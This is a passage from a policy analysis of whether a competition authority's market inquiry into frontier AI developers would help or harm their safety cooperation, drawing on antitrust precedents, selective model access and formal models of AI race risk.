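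A narrow exemption could partly separate the two motives. Congress could limit it to named dangers, give it an expiry date, put officials in the meetings and keep the ban on discussing prices or customers. Developers that only wanted protection from competition would gain less from an exemption on these terms. Another of the Chamber's experts would avoid the problem altogether by having the government regulate frontier AI directly. If the law required every developer to pass the same test before release, the companies would not need to agree on one, but legislators would have to write the rule and officials would have to keep it current.

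An American exemption would not bind authorities in Brussels or London. Developers that sell worldwide would still have to satisfy the European conditions, and an authority that opened a market inquiry could examine the same agreement.

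## Would a market inquiry help or harm safety cooperation?

No authority has yet run a binding inquiry into competition among frontier AI developers, so nobody has measured how one would affect their safety work. The available evidence comes from other industries, and other claims about the effect rely on argument, including some mathematical models.

| What the inquiry does | Likely effect on safety cooperation | What the claim rests on |
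|---|---|---|
| Collects documents on contacts between developers | Harm | Cases from other industries, none of them a clear example from a market inquiry |
| Orders access to models, data or weights | Harm, unless the order has safety exceptions | Mostly argument |
| Adds competitors at the frontier | Harm in most models | Formal models and a behavioural experiment |
| Publishes facts about developers' capabilities | Disputed | Models that disagree |
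| Sets up a common testing body | Help | Open Banking for the method, argument for AI |
| States which cooperation is acceptable | Help | Guidance on environmental agreements |

### Documents that end up in a cartel case

An inquiry would probably ask developers for records of their dealings with one another, because such contacts can reveal coordination. In the UK, the Enterprise Act limits what the CMA may disclose from these records but lets it use them in its other work, including cartel cases. EU law is formally stricter, because the Commission may use what it collects in a sector inquiry only for that inquiry. But the Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the Commission may open a new investigation to check something it learned in an earlier one.

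The Commission's pharmaceuticals inquiry led to such a case. It began with surprise inspections in January 2008 and ended in July 2009, when the Commission also opened a case against the French drug maker Servier for paying rivals to delay cheaper copies of a medicine. In 2014 the Commission fined Servier and five other companies €428 million, although the EU courts later reduced Servier's share. Published findings can also help private plaintiffs. The subscribers who sued four AI developers in September 2026 relied on public statements, and an official account of the developers' meetings would give them more evidence.

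The best evidence that legal scrutiny can end cooperation comes from insurance. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had promised to cut the emissions linked to the policies they sold. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 American state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal. AXA, Allianz and others left within weeks, although no court had ruled against the alliance.

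Those letters came from officials who opposed the alliance's aims, whereas a market inquiry starts without an accusation. AI developers also seem harder to deter from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement two months after the FTC finished its compulsory study of cloud partnerships. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the same four companies signed the White House accord, which commits its signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards", as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. But the FTC had not asked about safety work, so its study is only weak evidence that developers would keep cooperating during an inquiry that did.

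### Orders that clash with safeguards

Many developers offer their best models only through an interface they control, so that they can monitor use and cut off abusers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this practice, called structured access, to earlier research on model release. An order to serve every customer on equal terms could weaken structured access. If a developer suspended a competing application maker over suspicious requests, the competitor could complain of discrimination, and the developer might hesitate to act next time. Besanson therefore exempts abuse prevention from the proposed rule on equal service.

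Data-sharing orders create more copies to steal, and the data is only as secure as its least secure recipient. An order to publish weights would widen access the most because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, it would make a model easier to use for legitimate and malicious users alike.

In its browser inquiry, the CMA responded to Apple's security argument by concluding that minimum standards could replace a ban. That method suits disputes over interfaces but is a poor fit for model weights, because a developer cannot recall published weights the way a browser maker can patch a mistake.

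*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers publish a small model that resembles their frontier model closely enough for safety research but is too weak to replace it commercially. This would help outside researchers without exposing the most dangerous capabilities. It would do almost nothing to reduce concentration, because the small model is designed not to compete.

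### Selective access as safeguard and foreclosure

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. They could use it only to find and fix flaws.

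The safety case for the programme is clear, since defenders could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Madhavi Singh argues in *ProMarket* that it also raises competition concerns. Google could secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and the criteria for choosing members were unclear. Singh also notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. The safety and competition cases can both be right. Singh suggests that the Justice Department issue a review letter limiting how long the exclusivity lasts and what members may exchange.

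Besanson's model explains why outsiders struggle to judge whether a developer is sincere about the danger of a model it restricts. A developer that also sells applications gains from widening the gap between its restricted and public models, and from shutting more rivals out of the restricted one, whether or not the danger is real. Besanson suggests a warning level, reached when the size of the gap multiplied by the share of customers excluded exceeds 0.2. If the restricted model were 50% better and half the customers lacked it, the result would be 0.25, and the developer would have to justify itself.

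It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for wider release, and admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need. Besanson judged that Anthropic's programme met these requirements in April 2026.

Even a sincere restriction may do little for safety. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they install their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If members need three months to repair their systems and attackers could get a comparable model in six, the restriction protects people. If attackers could get one in a month, most of the safety benefit disappears, but the members keep their commercial lead. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of a strong coding model within weeks of the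 Mythos announcement.

The limits on access may also come from the government rather than the developer. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to about 120. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, says frontier models have moved into "state-mediated distribution". If so, a competition authority would be wrong to blame Anthropic for the size of the group, and an authority in London could do little about the White House's role.

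### Does adding competitors make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that it does. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Skill varies at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

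In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose all teams choose s and one of them trims its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d ÷ μ, and each extra win is worth e × s more than a win by an equally careful rival. But the team already wins one race in n, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it d ÷ n. Gain and cost balance at

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

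with full safety whenever the result is 1 or more. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

Gan reaches a similar result by another route. Each developer decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by more than

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

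Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers and Gan's figures, the threshold for accepting the delay is about 8.3% a month. If a rule bound all three, the threshold would fall to 0.25%, because no developer could gain on another.

The table sets μ at 1 for the older model and uses Gan's main scenario for the newer one.

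| Developers | Disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues, enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues, enmity 0.25 | Catastrophe risk, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 81% |

Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and fits the model to it, so none of these figures is a forecast. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap is much smaller but still there.

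*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the older model assumes a single race with one winner and a disaster that hurts all teams equally. Real developers release several models a year and can respond to one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed, and beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though winning has negative expected value. The paper finds that consolidation can help under some conditions, but so can adding a cautious, publicly run competitor.

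Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is high enough, both slow down without any agreement, because a disaster would end their profits too. When the risk is low, they race, and at levels in between they may do either.

People also seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed in a race game chose the unsafe option more often. They were not running AI companies, but the result is a reason to be cautious about remedies that bring in a competitor and leave it far behind the leaders.

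How much this matters for an inquiry depends on the remedy. Requiring fair access to models would mostly add application makers, who are not in the race. Orders on compute could add a frontier developer, and an order to publish weights could add many. Lower enmity could offset the effect of new entrants, since the formula gives the same level of safety if the number of teams doubles and enmity halves. Cooperation may reduce enmity, as Felstead argues, so an inquiry that both added rivals and discouraged them from cooperating would harm safety most.

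### The view that competition lowers risk

The EU antitrust chief's view that competition reduces AI risk (reported by Law360) is most convincing for everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one model provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because it can't collect the full value of a safer model from its customers.

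Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the reasoning is weaker. Customers can punish a supplier for bad advice but not for a disaster that harms other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms affect third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them, and that extra testing can reduce a developer's market share. Concentration does not solve this problem, because a monopolist would also ignore much of the harm to others.

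Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can push firms to release too early when being first is profitable. It can also make them wait too long, because each wants to learn from the others' mistakes. The effect of competition therefore depends partly on how much of its advantage the first firm to release can keep.

Some competition remedies might help here. In Gan's main scenario, if arriving first counted half as much, the risk with three developers would fall from 75% to 49%. A right to move work from one model to another could reduce the advantage of arriving first, since an early lead would lock in fewer customers. It could also increase that advantage if customers rushed to each new leader. Gan's model leaves out customers' choices, so it cannot show which would happen.

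Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals too.

### What an inquiry could add to safety

An authority with compulsory powers could establish facts that developers now reveal selectively, such as how far their unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh show why this might help. When capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that teams take more risks the more they know about one another. But their teams move only once, while real developers can respond when a rival accelerates, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better. The same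 facts would also help companies coordinate on prices or release dates. To limit that risk, an authority could give detailed figures to a public body and publish only a summary.

An inquiry could also create an institution to run a common safety test for AI models, with developers made to pay for it by an order like the one behind Open Banking. The CMA would have to tie the order to a competition problem. It could argue that buyers cannot compare the safety of competing models, much as pet owners could not compare vets' prices, and require every developer to publish its test results. Businesses would then have a reason to choose the model that failed less often.

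The Competition Act's ban does not apply to agreements made to comply with a legal requirement, so developers that worked together under such an order from the CMA would be protected in the UK, but not in the United States. The CMA could not easily use its order-making power to impose a pause, because the main benefit would go to people outside the market. It could instead recommend legislation, as it did for digital platforms in 2020.

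### Public-interest grounds

The CMA can consider product safety when it chooses remedies, because the law lets it preserve customer benefits such as higher quality. Protection for everyone else depends on the public interest grounds that ministers set. The current ground, national security, might already cover a model that helps attackers break into critical systems. If not, the business secretary could add AI safety as a ground.

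Ministers have quickly changed the equivalent list of public interest grounds for mergers. In October 2008 they added financial stability so that Lloyds could take over HBOS, a failing bank, despite the competition authority's concerns. Eight years later the CMA required Open Banking because too few customers were leaving the largest banks, including Lloyds. The takeover may have prevented a collapse, but it shows that a public interest ground can protect a concentrated market long after the emergency ends, so an AI safety ground would need an expiry date.

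South African market inquiries consider the public interest, but the list of public interest concerns does not include safety. The authority can still recommend an exemption, as it did for news publishers, and ministers can act fast. In March 2020 the government exempted some cooperation among hospitals and among banks to deal with the pandemic.

A competition regulator can permit cooperation without new legislation, as the CMA has done for environmental agreements. In guidance published in October 2023, it gave examples of acceptable cooperation, invited companies to discuss plans in advance, and promised not to fine them if it raised no concerns at that stage. The Fairtrade Foundation almost immediately consulted the CMA about a plan for supermarkets to commit to buying more Fairtrade goods, and the CMA raised no objection.

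Agreements to withdraw something are harder to permit. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority examined a plan by power companies to close five old coal plants together. It estimated that consumers would pay about €75 million more a year for electricity and gain about €30 million a year in environmental benefits, and concluded that the plan would break competition law. The government then forced the plants to close by setting efficiency standards. A pacing agreement resembles the coal plan more than the Fairtrade one, so such guidance would probably not cover it.

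### How to design an inquiry that spares safety cooperation

The terms of reference matter most because they determine which documents the authority requests. An inquiry into compute contracts and the terms of model access has little need for records of incident reports or joint tests. The authority could leave those records out unless it had grounds to think that developers had also discussed prices, customers or release dates. It could also publicly commit not to pass technical safety material to its cartel team. An agreement between developers on the pace of AI development should go to the government or the legislature, since an inquiry cannot protect it from foreign courts.

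Any access order should let a developer refuse or suspend a customer for listed safety reasons, provided the developer applies the same rules to its own applications and keeps records that the authority can check. The order should not cover the weights of models above a set level of capability. Gan argues for treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. That argument supports a similar division here, although Gan accepts that it does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless.

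Competition officials can't judge whether a model is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could advise them on that and on whether a less restrictive safeguard would work. Its role should be limited to this advice, because it depends partly on developers' willingness to give it early access to models, and they might refuse if its staff gathered evidence for competition cases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further, proposing that regulators rather than developers decide who gets which level of access. That would remove developers' commercial motives from the decision, but regulators would need enough staff to process applications before the model went out of date.

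To assess selective access, the authority could apply Besanson's conditions, ask whether attackers have a substitute, and check the answers against internal documents.

| Question | Answer that suggests a safeguard | Answer that suggests foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| When did the safety reason appear? | In test results, before the developer chose its partners | After a rival complained |
| Who gets access? | Everyone with a comparable need, including competitors | Commercial partners, while similar firms wait |
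| What may partners do with the model? | Defensive work only | Improve the products they sell |
| When does the restriction end? | When the developer meets published conditions | At the developer's discretion |
| Could attackers use something else? | Not before partners finish their repairs | Yes, a comparable model is already available |

No single answer would be enough to show whether a restriction is legitimate. A developer may have an honest reason for starting with its existing customers, whose security it knows, and a dishonest one may write excellent test reports. The authority could presume that a restriction is legitimate if the developer meets the published conditions, and investigate only when several answers suggest otherwise. It should repeat the check with each major release, because a restriction that protects people at first may within months protect only the developer's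 sales.
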